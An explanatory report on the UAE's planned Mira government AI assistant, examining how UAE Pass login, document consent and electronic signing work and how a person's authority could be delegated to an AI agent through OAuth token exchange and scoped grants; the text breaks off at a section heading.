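# How the UAE's Mira assistant would use UAE Pass and personal data to submit applications for people

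## What the UAE has announced about Mira

Mira is an AI assistant through which the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to deliver its services. Its official English name is the UAE Government Concierge Agent. The government announced Mira on 23 November 2026 and plans to open it to the public from March 2027. People will tell Mira what they need in their own words, and it will identify the right service, prepare the application using records the state already holds, and submit it.

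The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Federal bodies run some services and the emirates run others, so a person who needs to deal with several of them has had to find out which one handles each task. People already do much of this online, and can use the smartphone app UAE Pass to identify themselves and sign documents. The UAE Government's *The UAE Pass app* describes it as the first national digital identity.

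Mira has not launched, so public information about it comes from speeches, Cabinet decisions, a few government web pages and press coverage. Most of this material covers what Mira will achieve, with very little on how it will work.

### How Mira differs from U-Ask

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps in other software to reach a goal, and does not only answer questions. Ask an ordinary chatbot how to renew a passport and it returns instructions. An agent with the same request can open the passport service, fill in the fields, attach the documents and send the form. The definition in UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) is close to this one: agentic AI understands requests, analyses information and carries out tasks on a person's behalf, choosing the steps and using whatever tools are available. (The Arabic term translates literally as "assisting AI",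 which is why some English reports of the same policy speak of "assistive AI".)

That official text also limits agents to "permitted" and "authorised" actions, but it does not specify who gives permission. Permission from the passport holder would be a different safeguard from permission from the agency that runs the passport service.

The government already has a conversational assistant, U-Ask. It uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to interpret and answer questions and guide people to the right service. It converses in Arabic and English and can translate its responses into more than 30 languages. According to the UAE Government, U-Ask also has UAE Pass login and direct software connections to government systems, and it makes transactions easier to complete, particularly for older people and people with disabilities. The difference between U-Ask and Mira is therefore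 one of degree.

U-Ask directs people to a service, but officials stress that Mira would also complete the transaction. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's Prime Minister, said at the launch that Mira will not only answer questions about government transactions but carry them out. Saleh Al Hammouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, made the same distinction in Al Bayan's *«ميرة».. مساعد شخصي يعيد رسم مستقبل الخدمات الحكومية* (2026), a collection of reactions to the launch. Earlier services supplied information and digital forms, Al Hammouri said, while Mira would complete the transaction on the person's behalf. Al Hammouri was commenting from outside the project, so this is an interpretation of the announcement, not evidence about the design. The distinction matters because someone who gets a poor answer from a question-answering assistant has a chance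 to notice before acting on it, whereas an agent that misunderstands may already have sent an application to the authority.

### The launch on 23 November 2026

Sheikh Mohammed, who is also the UAE's Vice President and the ruler of Dubai, launched Mira at Expo City Dubai before what he described as the 1,000 most important officials in the federal government. In his speech, reported at length in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), he promised a single interface for all government services, in the form of a personal assistant on the phone of "every citizen, resident and visitor". His examples were a parent asking how a child is doing at a government school, a patient keeping track of appointments and talking to a doctor by phone, an investor renewing contracts, a retired person asking about a pension, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card.

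Officials did not all describe the same group of users. Saseendran (2026) reported in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, who runs the government's AI agent programme, called Mira the first government assistant designed for all citizens and residents. That description leaves out visitors. Two days later Sheikh Mohammed spoke of everyone who uses UAE government services, which could include visitors. The difference may just be loose wording. But the state generally holds far less information about a tourist than about someone who has lived and worked in the country for ten years, so an assistant that relies on existing records has less to work with for tourists.

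Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister under Al Gergawi, gave the timetable. The rollout begins in March 2027 with a priority group of services covering residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. Other services will follow in phases, and the government aims to make all its services available through Mira by the end of 2027.

*UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services*, a report by the Dubai radio station TAG 91.1, gives more detail on the first services. Parents will see test scores and absences and book appointments with teachers. Patients will follow up appointments and test results. Employers will get help with work permits, employee contracts, renewals and their targets for hiring Emirati citizens. The station also mentioned a shortened passport renewal and listed English, Arabic and Tagalog among Mira's languages.

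These services require very different work from an agent. To show a parent a test score, it has to find the right record and display it to the right person. To renew a residence permit, it has to collect facts from several places, put them into an application and send it to the deciding authority, the government body that grants or refuses the permit. A mistake with a test score can misinform a parent or show a stranger a child's marks, while a mistake with a renewal can lead to someone losing a permit. The official lists don't separate the two kinds of service, and early success with school marks and clinic appointments would be little evidence of how well Mira will handle permits.

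Sultan Al Jaber, the Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology, said at the launch that the ministry had merged 15 services for industrial investors into one, cut some transactions from five days to five minutes, and saved its staff about 14,600 working hours a year. 24.ae's fuller account, *الإمارات تطلق "ميرة".. مساعداً حكومياً بالذكاء الاصطناعي ينجز المعاملات بالمحادثة* (2026), makes clear that he was describing the ministry's redesign of its own procedures. TAG 91.1's story lists these figures among Mira's features, so a reader could easily mistake them for Mira's results.

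One of Al Jaber's other figures is relevant to Mira. The ministry reduced the number of fields an investor must fill in from 275 to zero. Simplification can remove many fields, but an application still has to contain some facts about the applicant, and if the applicant doesn't type them in, they must come from another source. Officials have said that Mira would use data and documents that government bodies already hold.

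There is still no settled way to judge whether Mira works. In Al Bayan's collection of reactions, Al-Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, proposed measuring the time Mira saves, the steps it removes and the share of transactions it completes at the first attempt. Al Hammouri wanted to add people's trust and satisfaction. These are sensible measures of convenience, but none directly counts wrong applications. An application with an outdated address would still count as completed at the first attempt if the authority accepted it.

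### The Cabinet's order and the 50% target

Mira belongs to a larger programme that began in April 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed announced a framework to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and reports Sheikh Mohammed's remark that AI models can now run a series of actions "without human intervention". It is unclear how the government will count to 50%, since a sector, a service and an operation differ greatly in size.

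Under the April announcement, the government will also assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they implement the new standards. It promised a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact, so speed is not the only test. Still, an agency head who holds back a service because its records are unreliable would have to justify the delay.

At the same April meeting, the Cabinet approved two policies that an assistant like Mira would depend on. One makes digital records the official source of core data about people who use government services. Under the other, which can be called the collect-once rule, the government asks a person for a piece of information once, and agencies then share it securely with each other.

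The Cabinet met again on Wednesday 25 November 2026, two days after the launch, and reviewed the plan for Mira's rollout. Sheikh Mohammed ordered the creation of executive teams to speed up the work and instructed all federal entities to connect their services to Mira within Cabinet-approved timelines. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) carries the text from the state news agency, WAM, and TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed directs task force to 'accelerate work' on AI assistant* reported the same order. Neither gives the deadlines for particular agencies.

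This order is the firmest commitment so far because it binds agencies, while the launch speeches expressed an aim, but it applies only to federal agencies. Bin Taliah's goal for the end of 2027 was "all UAE government services", and the wording doesn't make clear whether that includes services run by the individual emirates. The April data-sharing policy also covers local entities and private companies, so the government evidently wants records to move between them and federal agencies. However, that policy lets agencies exchange records without requiring them to connect services to Mira by a given date.

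The Cabinet also approved a national strategy for AI agents that day, along with FedAI, a federal platform on which government bodies are to build and run them. The strategy repeats the 50% target and also aims to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time government operations take by at least 50%, and improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. Gulf News gave no baseline for the last target, and without one it's impossible to work out what error rate would meet it.

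### What officials have said about data and identity

The statements on personal data are brief but fairly consistent. Bin Taliah said Mira would draw on relevant information held by government entities and prepare and present the necessary documents for the person. According to 24.ae's summary of the announcement, Mira carries out services on people's behalf using their data and official documents.

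The wording is much less clear about whether the person must approve an application before Mira submits it. Al Bayan listed the steps that Mira will help with as reviewing the data, confirming requests and completing transactions, "according to the requirements of each service". The Arabic sentence has no subject for "reviewing" or "confirming", so it could describe a system that shows the person the finished application and waits for a yes, or one that runs the check itself without asking the person anything.

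How Mira will identify people is even less clear. Sheikh Mohammed said that Mira "knows" the person it is dealing with, which implies a login. UAE Pass is the most likely candidate, because U-Ask already uses it and a guide that the Cabinet approved in April encourages agencies to reuse existing digital identity systems in new projects. But Sheikh Mohammed, Al Gergawi and bin Taliah did not specify in their launch statements which UAE Pass functions Mira will use. Logging someone in, fetching their documents and signing for them are very different powers to give an agent.

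| Subject | What officials and launch reports have said | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Mira "knows" the person (Al Bayan) | How people log in, and which UAE Pass functions Mira will call |
| Personal data | Mira draws on relevant information that government entities hold (Saseendran) | Which records it reads for which service |
| Official documents | Mira prepares and presents the necessary documents (Saseendran) | Whether the person must release each document |
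| Acting for someone | Mira carries out services on people's behalf (24.ae) | What gives Mira that authority, and how far it extends |
| Approval | The steps include reviewing data and confirming requests, as each service requires (Al Bayan) | Who reviews and confirms, and whether any service can skip this |

The government's National Committee for Agentic AI has published a practical guide, in Arabic, that touches on some of these gaps. According to the UAE Government's summary, assistants should protect users' privacy and provide human support when people need it. The guide is general guidance for agencies that design services around AI agents, not a specification of Mira.

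### An invented case: Sara renews her son's permit

Sara, an invented UAE resident, sponsors her son, meaning his permission to live in the country depends on hers. His residence permit is about to expire, and she asks Mira to renew it.

Suppose the renewal requires proof of where Sara now rents and what she now earns. The federal identity authority sets the actual requirements for renewing a child's permit, and they may differ. Suppose also that Sara moved some months ago, and that one government system has her new tenancy contract while another still lists her old flat.

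Officials have named residency among the first services, so a request like this could come up soon after March 2027. If Mira works as they have described, it will have to identify Sara, confirm that she may act for her son, choose the right service, and find her tenancy and salary details. It will then prepare and submit the application, with or without her final approval, and the authority will grant or refuse the permit.

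With an ordinary online form, Sara would type in her new address herself. The old record might cause a query later, but the address she gave would be right. With Mira, she may not have to type anything. If Mira takes the address from the old record without checking with her, the authority will receive an application in Sara's name with her previous address.

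## How UAE Pass identifies people and signs for them

Sara will probably log in to Mira with UAE Pass. The UAE Design System, a set of design rules for government websites, makes UAE Pass the only login option by default, and an agency needs explicit permission to build another.

UAE Pass also asks people for consent to share their documents, and it signs documents for them. UAE law groups much of this together, since the definition of a digital identity on UAE Legislation covers access to transactions, signatures and seals. But a login, a consent and a signature are evidence of different facts, and an AI agent could take part in some of these steps without undermining that evidence.

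### Who runs UAE Pass and who uses it

According to the UAE Government, UAE Pass is a joint project of the federal Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), Digital Dubai and Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, and was launched at the Gitex technology exhibition in 2018. The state news agency's account in Aletihad (2026) also lists the Ministry of Interior, the Dubai Electronic Security Centre and the federal identity authority (ICP) as partners.

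Fast Company Middle East and Aletihad both reported that UAE Pass had more than 12 million registered users by July 2026. A year earlier, *UAE PASS evolving toward a smarter, people-first future* (Alzaabi, 2025) reported more than 11 million users and 1.5 million transactions a day. A registered user may have only a basic, unverified account, so the number of people who could sign an application with UAE Pass is probably lower.

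### Registration and verification

Most people register with an Emirates ID, the identity card of UAE citizens and residents. According to UAE Pass's developer documentation, the person scans the back of the card and confirms the details the app reads from it. UAE Pass then sends one-time codes to the person's mobile number and email address. Once the person has entered both codes and chosen a PIN for the app, they have a basic account.

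At this stage the person has shown that they control a phone number and an email address. They have not shown that the Emirates ID card is theirs, and they could have registered without one. A basic account gives limited access to services and cannot be used to sign anything. When someone logs in with it, UAE Pass does not provide an Emirates ID number, so Mira could not reliably match that person to government records.

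A person verifies their account by passing a face or fingerprint check. The UAE Government says registering by face takes under five minutes and requires no visit to a service centre. Verification gives the person what the documentation calls a qualified account, which can log in to every service, hold official documents and sign with the higher of UAE Pass's two grades of signature. To sign at that grade, the person enters a six-character password that mixes letters, numbers and special characters.

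Some people have an intermediate account, called an advanced account. They verified themselves through two older systems, SmartPass and Dubai ID, or with their Emirates ID PIN. They can also log in everywhere, but they cannot add documents. Their signature is of the lower grade and needs only a four-digit PIN.

Visitors can also get a verified profile. It carries a different identifier, the unified ID, and each service decides how to handle it. So the UAE Pass login would not itself prevent Mira from serving tourists.

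### Logging in

UAE Pass logins follow OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol through which a service can obtain limited data about a person from another system without handling that person's password. On a website the exchange has six steps:

1. The service sends the person's browser to the UAE Pass login page. The request identifies the service, lists the data it wants and gives an address to return to.
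2. The person types in their email address, mobile number or Emirates ID number. The browser displays a code, and a notification appears on the person's phone.
3. In the UAE Pass app, the person selects the matching code and confirms.
4. UAE Pass sends the browser back to the service with an authorisation code that works only once.
5. The service's server contacts UAE Pass directly. It hands over the authorisation code and its own credentials, and receives an access token, a string of characters that lasts an hour in the documentation's example.
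6. The service presents the token and receives the person's details.

The person takes part only in the second and third steps. The code on the screen ties the phone to one browser, which makes it harder to confirm someone else's login by mistake. Biometric Update's *UAE Pass gets security enhancement new uses as digital ID adoption soars* reported the code's introduction for websites in 2024 and noted that logging in to apps had not changed. If the service is an app on the same phone, it opens UAE Pass directly, the person confirms there, and the phone switches back to the app.

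UAE Pass's *Common Integration Issues* lists 18 details that the service can receive about a fully verified user. They include the user's names in English and Arabic, nationality, gender, mobile number, email address, Emirates ID number and account type. The list does not include home address, employer, salary or family members.

The documentation advises services to match people to their own records by Emirates ID number or by a permanent UAE Pass identifier, because users can change their phone number and email address. It also leaves each service to decide what a person may do after logging in. For companies, UAE Pass verifies the individual and the service decides whether that person may represent the firm. The same division would presumably apply to families. UAE Pass can verify Sara's identity, but the service would need another record to confirm that she may act for her son.

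An agent could easily work inside a session that a person has opened, but the login does not prove that the person approved what the agent did later. Suppose someone logs in at nine o'clock, asks Mira a question and puts the phone down. If Mira sends an application at half past nine, the service has a valid login but no evidence that the person read or agreed to the application, which did not exist when they logged in. The login shows only that someone with access to the right phone was present at the start of the session. Ordinary websites have the same gap, but it matters less there because the person who logged in usually also fills in the form and submits it.

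One government system can use UAE Pass to check a token that another system obtained. The reply shows whether the token is still valid, which service it belongs to, which person it identifies and what access it gives. None of the documented fields records whether a person or an AI agent made the request. If Mira were registered as its own service, the token would at least identify Mira, but it would look the same whether Sara had pressed a button or Mira had acted alone.

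### Sharing a document

UAE Pass lets organisations share a person's documents with that person's consent. UAE Pass's *Key concepts & Roles* gives the example of a bank that needs a customer's salary certificate from the customer's employer. The bank asks the employer, which holds the data, and the employer sends UAE Pass a consent request. According to UAE Pass's *Send Consent Request*, this request identifies the customer by Emirates ID or passport number and triggers a notification in their app asking whether they agree to share the documents with the requester. If the customer approves, the employer has consent to release the certificate.

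UAE Pass's *Scope & Limitations* restricts the function to people with fully verified accounts, who can give their approval only in the mobile app. The function can release only whole documents, not individual facts from them. To prove her address this way, Sara would have to release her entire tenancy contract, which would normally also show her rent and her landlord's name.

People can also send consent requests to each other. Etihad Credit Bureau has announced a service that lets one resident check another's credit score, with that person's consent, before agreeing to a rental or a private deal, according to Gulf News' *New Dh80 UAE Pass feature will make lives easier for tenants, owners*.

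An agent could start a request like this without weakening it, because the person still decides on their phone. Mira could work out that a renewal needs a salary certificate, ask for it, and wait for the person to approve. But that approval covers only the release of the certificate. The person has not agreed to the application Mira then writes with it, or confirmed that the certificate is up to date.

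A button labelled "Continue with UAE PASS" can both log users in and share their documents, which can make the sharing less obvious. Under UAE Pass's design guidelines, services should tell users clearly that by continuing they are handing over digital copies.

Mira may not use this function, because UAE Pass offers it only to private organisations and directs government bodies to the Government Service Bus, a shared connection between government systems. Bin Taliah said Mira will draw on information that government entities hold, which would fit with using the bus. Officials have not said whether Sara would get a consent request on her phone when Mira requests her documents over the bus. If she would not, Mira could collect them without her seeing any request.

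### Signing

An electronic signature is data attached to an electronic document that shows a particular person agreed to it. The signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and a certificate that links the key to the signer's name. To sign a document, software computes its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the text, and applies the key to the hash. Anyone with the certificate can then check that the signature matches the key and the document.

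The key is probably stored on a UAE Pass server, not on the person's phone. In one version of the process, the service sends UAE Pass a document's hash, and UAE Pass signs it and sends it back. The sample signing requests also carry the label "server". Neither detail is explicit about where the key is stored, but both would be hard to explain if it were on the phone. The person controls the key remotely with a signing password.

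UAE Pass's *Signing Guide* requires a service to log the person in with UAE Pass before asking for a signature, so that the service can check that the person signing is the one who logged in. The service then uses its own credentials to get a signing token, which is separate from the login token and lasts ten minutes. It uploads the document as a PDF and specifies where the signature should appear. UAE Pass returns the address of a signing page, the service sends the person's browser there, and the person enters the signing password. The service can then download the signed file.

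This separation is a useful safeguard because an agent inside a logged-in session cannot sign, and even with a signing token it should get no further than the page that asks for the password. It could still do nearly all the work before that point, including writing the application, turning it into a PDF and bringing the person to the signing page.

When a service checks a signed file, UAE Pass returns the signer's name, the time of signing and whether the signature is valid for the whole document. Services must store a timestamp and proof of the certificate's status inside the file so that the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires. But the documentation says elsewhere that services can verify a signer's details for up to three years, which could be too short for a dispute over something like a pension.

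A valid signature does not prove that the signer read the document. Services can choose whether UAE Pass lets the person view the PDF before signing, and both full sample requests in the documentation skip that view. A person can also sign several documents by entering the password once, and one version of the software allows ten at a time. When a service sends only the hash, UAE Pass never receives the text and can't display it, so the person has to trust the service to show the right document.

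These options are reasonable for a company whose staff sign routine paperwork they have already seen. They are riskier with an agent, because the agent may have written the documents minutes earlier. If Mira put a permit renewal and an address declaration in the same batch, Sara could sign both while thinking about only one.

Another UAE Pass feature may suit Mira better. UAE Pass's *Facial Biometric Transactions Confirmation* describes an extra check that a service can require before a transaction goes ahead. The person sees a confirmation screen in the app and then passes a face check, as UAE Pass's *Obtain Authorization Code* explains. Verified residents and verified visitors can both use it. Under UAE Pass's *Generic Implementation Guidelines*, each service gets separate credentials for this check.

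Because this check happens at the time of the transaction, it comes much closer to agreement than a login does. How close depends on what the screen shows. If it showed Sara the address in her application, she would have a chance to object, but if it only asked her to confirm a request from Mira, her confirmation would prove little more than a second login.

| Function | What it proves | What it does not prove |
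|---|---|---|
| Login | Someone with access to the person's phone and UAE Pass app confirmed the start of a session | That they read or agreed to anything later in the session, or may act for someone else |
| Document sharing | The person approved the release of a document to a particular requester | That the document is up to date, or that they agree to the application that uses it |
| Signing | Someone used the person's key and signing password on this exact document at this time | That the person read it, or that its contents are true |
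| Face confirmation | The person was present and confirmed a request at the time of a transaction | That they knew the details, unless the screen displayed them |

### If an agent could trigger the signature

The most convenient design would let Mira sign as well. Sara could store her signing password with Mira, or the government could build a way for Mira to use her key without the password. Sara would ask for the renewal once and never see a signing page.

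UAE Pass would return the same result if Mira triggered the signature instead of Sara, giving Sara's name, a time and a confirmation that the signature is valid. Today an agency that receives this result can reasonably infer that Sara decided to sign, because only she should know the password. If Mira could trigger signatures, the agency could not tell which of them had decided. Sara could also plausibly blame Mira for any document she had signed herself.

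People often sign things without reading them, and some share their passwords with an assistant or a relative, so the inference is already imperfect. But a person who signs without reading still has a chance to stop. Sara might skim the page and notice her old address. If Mira signs, she never gets that chance, and the error goes to the authority with her signature on it.

Sara might still want Mira to handle routine renewals without asking her each time. The record should then show that Mira acted with her permission. UAE Pass already offers organisations an e-seal, which marks a document as coming from the organisation and not from an individual. A government body could seal an application that Mira prepared. Sara's own signature would keep its present meaning, and nobody would mistake the seal for it. Whether the law would accept the seal in place of her signature is a separate question.

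### Sara logs in

Sheikh Mohammed described Mira as an assistant on people's phones, so suppose that Sara uses it as an app. When she chooses to log in to Mira, UAE Pass opens on the same phone. She confirms, and the phone takes her back to Mira. Her account is fully verified, so Mira receives her name, nationality, contact details and Emirates ID number.

She then asks Mira to renew her son's permit. The login is good evidence of who is asking, but it came with no details about her son, her flat or her salary. Mira has to find those in other records, and the obvious way to search is by her Emirates ID number. The number is correct, but it will match her records both in the system that has her new tenancy contract and in the one that still lists her old flat.

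## How authority passes from a person to an AI agent

Once Sara has logged in and asked for the renewal, Mira has to access the systems that hold her tenancy contract, her salary and her son's permit. The agencies that run those systems need some basis for granting access, and officials have not published how Mira will get that permission. Software can act for a person in two established ways, impersonation and delegation, which leave very different records.

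### Impersonation and delegation

In impersonation, the software uses the person's own session, so its requests appear to every service to come from that person. If Mira worked this way, it would use Sara's login on each system, and the identity authority would receive a request that looked as if Sara had sent it. In delegation, the software has its own identity and carries a separate grant naming the person it acts for, so the authority would see that the request came from Mira, acting for Sara.

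*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both arrangements. It is a proposed internet standard from January 2020 that extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind UAE Pass logins. Under its definition, software that impersonates someone has all of that person's rights within a defined area and is "indistinguishable" from the person there, so the services that receive its requests can't tell the two apart. A system can still limit the software's access to one service, a few minutes or a single use.

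This matters most in the audit log, a record of what the system read, did and was told, kept so that someone can check it later. Suppose Mira reads a tenancy record, picks the old address and sends the application. The agencies' logs might then contain these invented entries:

| Event | Log under impersonation | Log under delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | 9:28, Sara read her tenancy record | 9:28, Mira read Sara's tenancy record under grant 417 |
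| Sending the application | 9:30, Sara submitted a renewal | 9:30, Mira submitted a renewal for Sara under grant 417 |

If Sara complained about the address, an investigator with the first log would first have to work out whether she or Mira had chosen it. With the second log, the investigator could go straight to Mira's records. Mira could keep such records under impersonation too, but the deciding authority would then depend on Mira's operator to say which actions were Sara's.

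Impersonation can also hide an AI agent's limits. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and opens every patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video. The doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the portal had received information about this limit, it could have requested that a human review the video.

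### The "act" field

RFC 8693 lets a service check that a person has delegated authority to an agent. The agent sends two tokens, one identifying the person and one identifying itself, to an authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. It can also specify the service it needs to contact and the scope it requests, meaning the actions and data the delegated authority would cover. The server checks both tokens against its own rules and issues a new one. In the new token, the "sub" (subject) field names the person and the "act" (actor) field names the agent.

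The main part of a token for Sara's request might look like this, with plain words in place of the identifiers and numeric times in a real one:

```
{
  "sub": "Sara",
  "act": { "sub": "Mira" },
  "aud": "residence permit service",
  "scope": "prepare-renewal",
  "exp": "10:15 today"
}
```

The "aud" (audience) field names the service that should accept the token, and "exp" gives its expiry time. Sara's own login token could include a "may_act" field naming Mira as allowed to act for her. The server can check that field before issuing a token, which makes it harder for another program that obtains her login token to get authority to act for her.

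Mira could use this standard and still impersonate people. The agent's token is optional, and a request with only the person's token cannot produce delegation. Even when the server receives both tokens, its operator decides whether the new token will name both the person and the agent. To tell whether Mira impersonates them, people would need to know whether its tokens contain an "act" field.

UAE Pass does not document an "act" field, which would identify the agent acting for a person, even in its replies to token checks. RFC 8693 defines this field for both tokens and these replies, so the operators of UAE Pass could add it without inventing a format.

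### What a grant should contain

The "act" field identifies the agent, but a government agency also needs to know what the person agreed to. South and colleagues want any service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted specific actions.

In this design, the person first logs in with an identity provider, presumably UAE Pass in the UAE, and registers the agent there. The agent then uses three linked tokens. An ordinary login token identifies the person. A second token describes the agent, with a unique identifier and, where useful, its known limitations. The person signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two so that nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. The delegation token should also state when the permission expires or where a service can check whether it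 has been revoked, and it can give an address for reporting what the agent did.

With a signature, Sara herself would confirm that Mira may act for her, whereas in a plain token exchange the authorisation server confirms it. She could in principle sign a one-page grant with UAE Pass, as she would any other document. That would prove she had authorised Mira to prepare an application, but not that she had approved the application itself.

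Defining the scope of the agent's authority is the hardest part. South and colleagues separate tasks, such as renewing a permit, from resources, such as a tenancy database. Conventional software can reliably enforce limits on resources, because it either lets a program into a database or keeps it out. A task described in everyday language is open to interpretation, and an attacker may trick the AI model into reading it too broadly. South and colleagues therefore recommend resource limits as the main barrier. In their proposal, the person describes what they want in their own words, an AI model turns this into a precise list of permissions, and the person reviews the list before it takes effect.

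South and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss mistakes in the list, and that people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. Sara's grant also can't ensure that Mira chooses the right address. It can keep Mira out of her medical file, but if it lets Mira read her address records, it covers both the new tenancy contract and the record of her old flat. Mira could use the wrong one without exceeding its authority.

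### A sample grant for Sara's renewal

A grant for the renewal could be short enough to read on a phone. The government has not published a form for one, so every entry here is invented:

| Part of the grant | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who grants it | Sara, through her verified UAE Pass account |
| Whom it concerns | Her son, whose residence record lists Sara as his sponsor |
| Which agent | Mira, under its own identifier |
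| Permitted actions | Prepare one application to renew her son's residence permit, and submit it after Sara approves the final version |
| Permitted data | Her son's current permit, Sara's current tenancy contract and her latest salary record |
| Forbidden actions | Changing any record, applying for another service, or signing as Sara |
| Passing it on | Mira may ask another agency's agent to fetch one of the listed records, and for nothing else |
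| Expiry | When Mira submits the application, or after seven days if that comes first |
| Revocation | Sara can cancel at any time in the app, and each agency checks that the grant is still valid before acting on it |
| Log | Each agency records its actions under the grant's number, and Sara can read the entries |

The data entry includes the word "current" so that Mira has a reason to compare the dates of the two address records, and so that Sara can cite the entry if Mira uses the old one. This would work only if the agencies' records show which contract is current.

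This grant ends with one application, so it could not cover next year's renewal. Officials may have something broader in mind. At the launch, according to Al Bayan, Al Gergawi described a government that understands, anticipates and meets people's needs. If Mira renewed Sara's permit before she asked, there would be no request to base a grant on. Mira would need either a standing permission, meaning approval given once for later actions, or a law that allows the government to act unasked.

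### When Mira calls another agency's agent

In remarks that Al Bayan printed in full, Sheikh Mohammed said Mira will coordinate with all the bodies concerned. Government bodies are to build their own agents on FedAI, so this could mean Mira will hand part of a task to another agency's agent.

Suppose Mira is renewing a child's permit and asks a tenancy registry's agent for Sara's contract, and that agent asks an archive's agent for the scanned file. Mira's authority covers three kinds of record and one application, but the registry's agent needs to read only the contract, and the archive's agent needs only one file. If each agent passes on no more access than the next one needs, a mistake or break-in at the archive exposes only that file. The archive's agent might end up with access to every record the state holds about Sara if agents could widen the access they pass on.

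*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires that each delegation step reduce the scope of authority and that nobody pass on more permission than they hold. It also recommends time limits and allows a cap on the number of steps.

RFC 8693 lets a token record the whole chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. When the archive's agent opens the file store, its token would name Sara as the subject and the archive's agent as the current actor, with the registry's agent and Mira nested inside as earlier actors. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so the file store must ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. Listing Mira in the chain therefore doesn't apply Mira's limits to later agents, and the authorisation server has to write the narrower scope into each new token.

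Agents that communicate in ordinary language can also misunderstand what they are allowed to do. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate the request precisely, for example as read-only access to two named columns of a dataset. The first agent or the person then approves that version, and it goes into the log. If an agent needs more access than its token covers, it should ask Sara. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and gaps, describes a protocol called CIBA that lets a program make a request on one device while the person approves it on another. Sara could receive the request on her phone even if she had closed Mira.

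Cancelling a grant is harder than narrowing it. Suppose Sara grants authority at 10:00 and the registry's agent gets its own token at 10:02, valid for an hour. If Sara cancels at 10:05, Mira's token stops working, but the registry's agent may still be able to read her contract until 11:02. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another is a one-time event that does not tie the two closely together. Jones and colleagues say it may be desirable to pass revocations on, but they leave that to whoever builds the system.

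Short token lifetimes reduce the problem, and one example token in the standard lasts a minute. Agencies could also check the grant every time an agent tries to use it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that looks up an agent's authority in the same record that governs an organisation's human delegates, checks at each use that the information is fresh, and issues a credential that works once. Under a system like that, the check at the next request should show that Sara had cancelled. But every agency would depend on a central record being available, and whoever runs that record could see each step. If Mira has already submitted the application, cancelling the grant won't recall it, and Sara would have to ask the authority to withdraw it.

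These chains have no agreed format yet. *AI Identity* reports that a US government project and industry guidance both treat this as a blocking gap for businesses. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the "act" field exists but existing specifications don't define a consistent way to use it when agents work across organisations. That draft was one engineer's proposal, and it expired on 1 November 2026.

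The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, announced a paper on how organisations can authenticate and authorise AI agents while keeping them accountable (*New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges*, 2025). Existing methods work reasonably well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation with the person present. They work less well when the agent crosses into another organisation or keeps working after the person has left. Replying to a request for information from the US standards agency NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said it was focusing on the gap between what users expect of agents and what developers have implemented.

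This may be easier for the UAE than for a group of private companies. The Cabinet can order federal bodies to connect to Mira, and presumably also to use one token format on FedAI. A chain that reached an emirate's tenancy registry or a private employer's payroll system would be harder to control.

### The people who already file papers for others

UAE residents already use typing centres, private offices whose staff fill in official forms for a fee. The customer is usually at the counter with the documents and can check the form before it is submitted. A typist who only fills in the form is writing down the customer's own application, so the customer's identity documents and signature would normally be enough. But a typist who kept the customer's login and filed something later would need separate written authority.

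Companies often have an employee or contractor file papers with government offices, and that person needs authority from the company in a form the agency can check. VATupdate's *Dubai Customs adopts UAE PASS for digital signing of declarations* (2026) reported that company representatives could sign customs declarations with UAE Pass from 10 May 2026, in place of the existing digital certificates. The signer must be an "Authorized Person", someone with the legal power to act for the company.

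The most formal of these arrangements is a power of attorney, a document in which one person authorises another to act for them. Husain's *How UAE residents can get a Power of Attorney (POA) instantly online* lists selling a car, managing property and going to court among its uses. It also reports that Abu Dhabi's judicial department now issues powers of attorney through a fully automated online service. The UAE Ministry of Justice's *Writing and authentication of contracts and deeds* lists a "Digital Power of Attorney" as a separate type of document that people can apply for.

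The federal pension authority, GPSSA, registers these representatives on its own system. The power of attorney must contain ID numbers and dates of issue and expiry, and the names must match those on the Emirates IDs. After approval, the representative's details should appear on the customer's account, where the representative can then manage requests and services. At the health ministry, MOHAP, a user only has to log in and enter another UAE Pass holder's Emirates ID number to invite that person to manage the account. The ministry's short instructions mention no expiry date and no way to limit what the invited person can do.

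Both arrangements are delegation in the engineers' sense, provided the helper logs in under their own name. If a resident gives a relative their UAE Pass PIN, the relative is impersonating them. Mira could not use the health ministry's invitation as it stands, because an AI agent has no Emirates ID. But the pension authority's record is close to what Mira needs, because it includes a named representative, a document that supports the representative's authority, and dates.

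### Acting for children and staff

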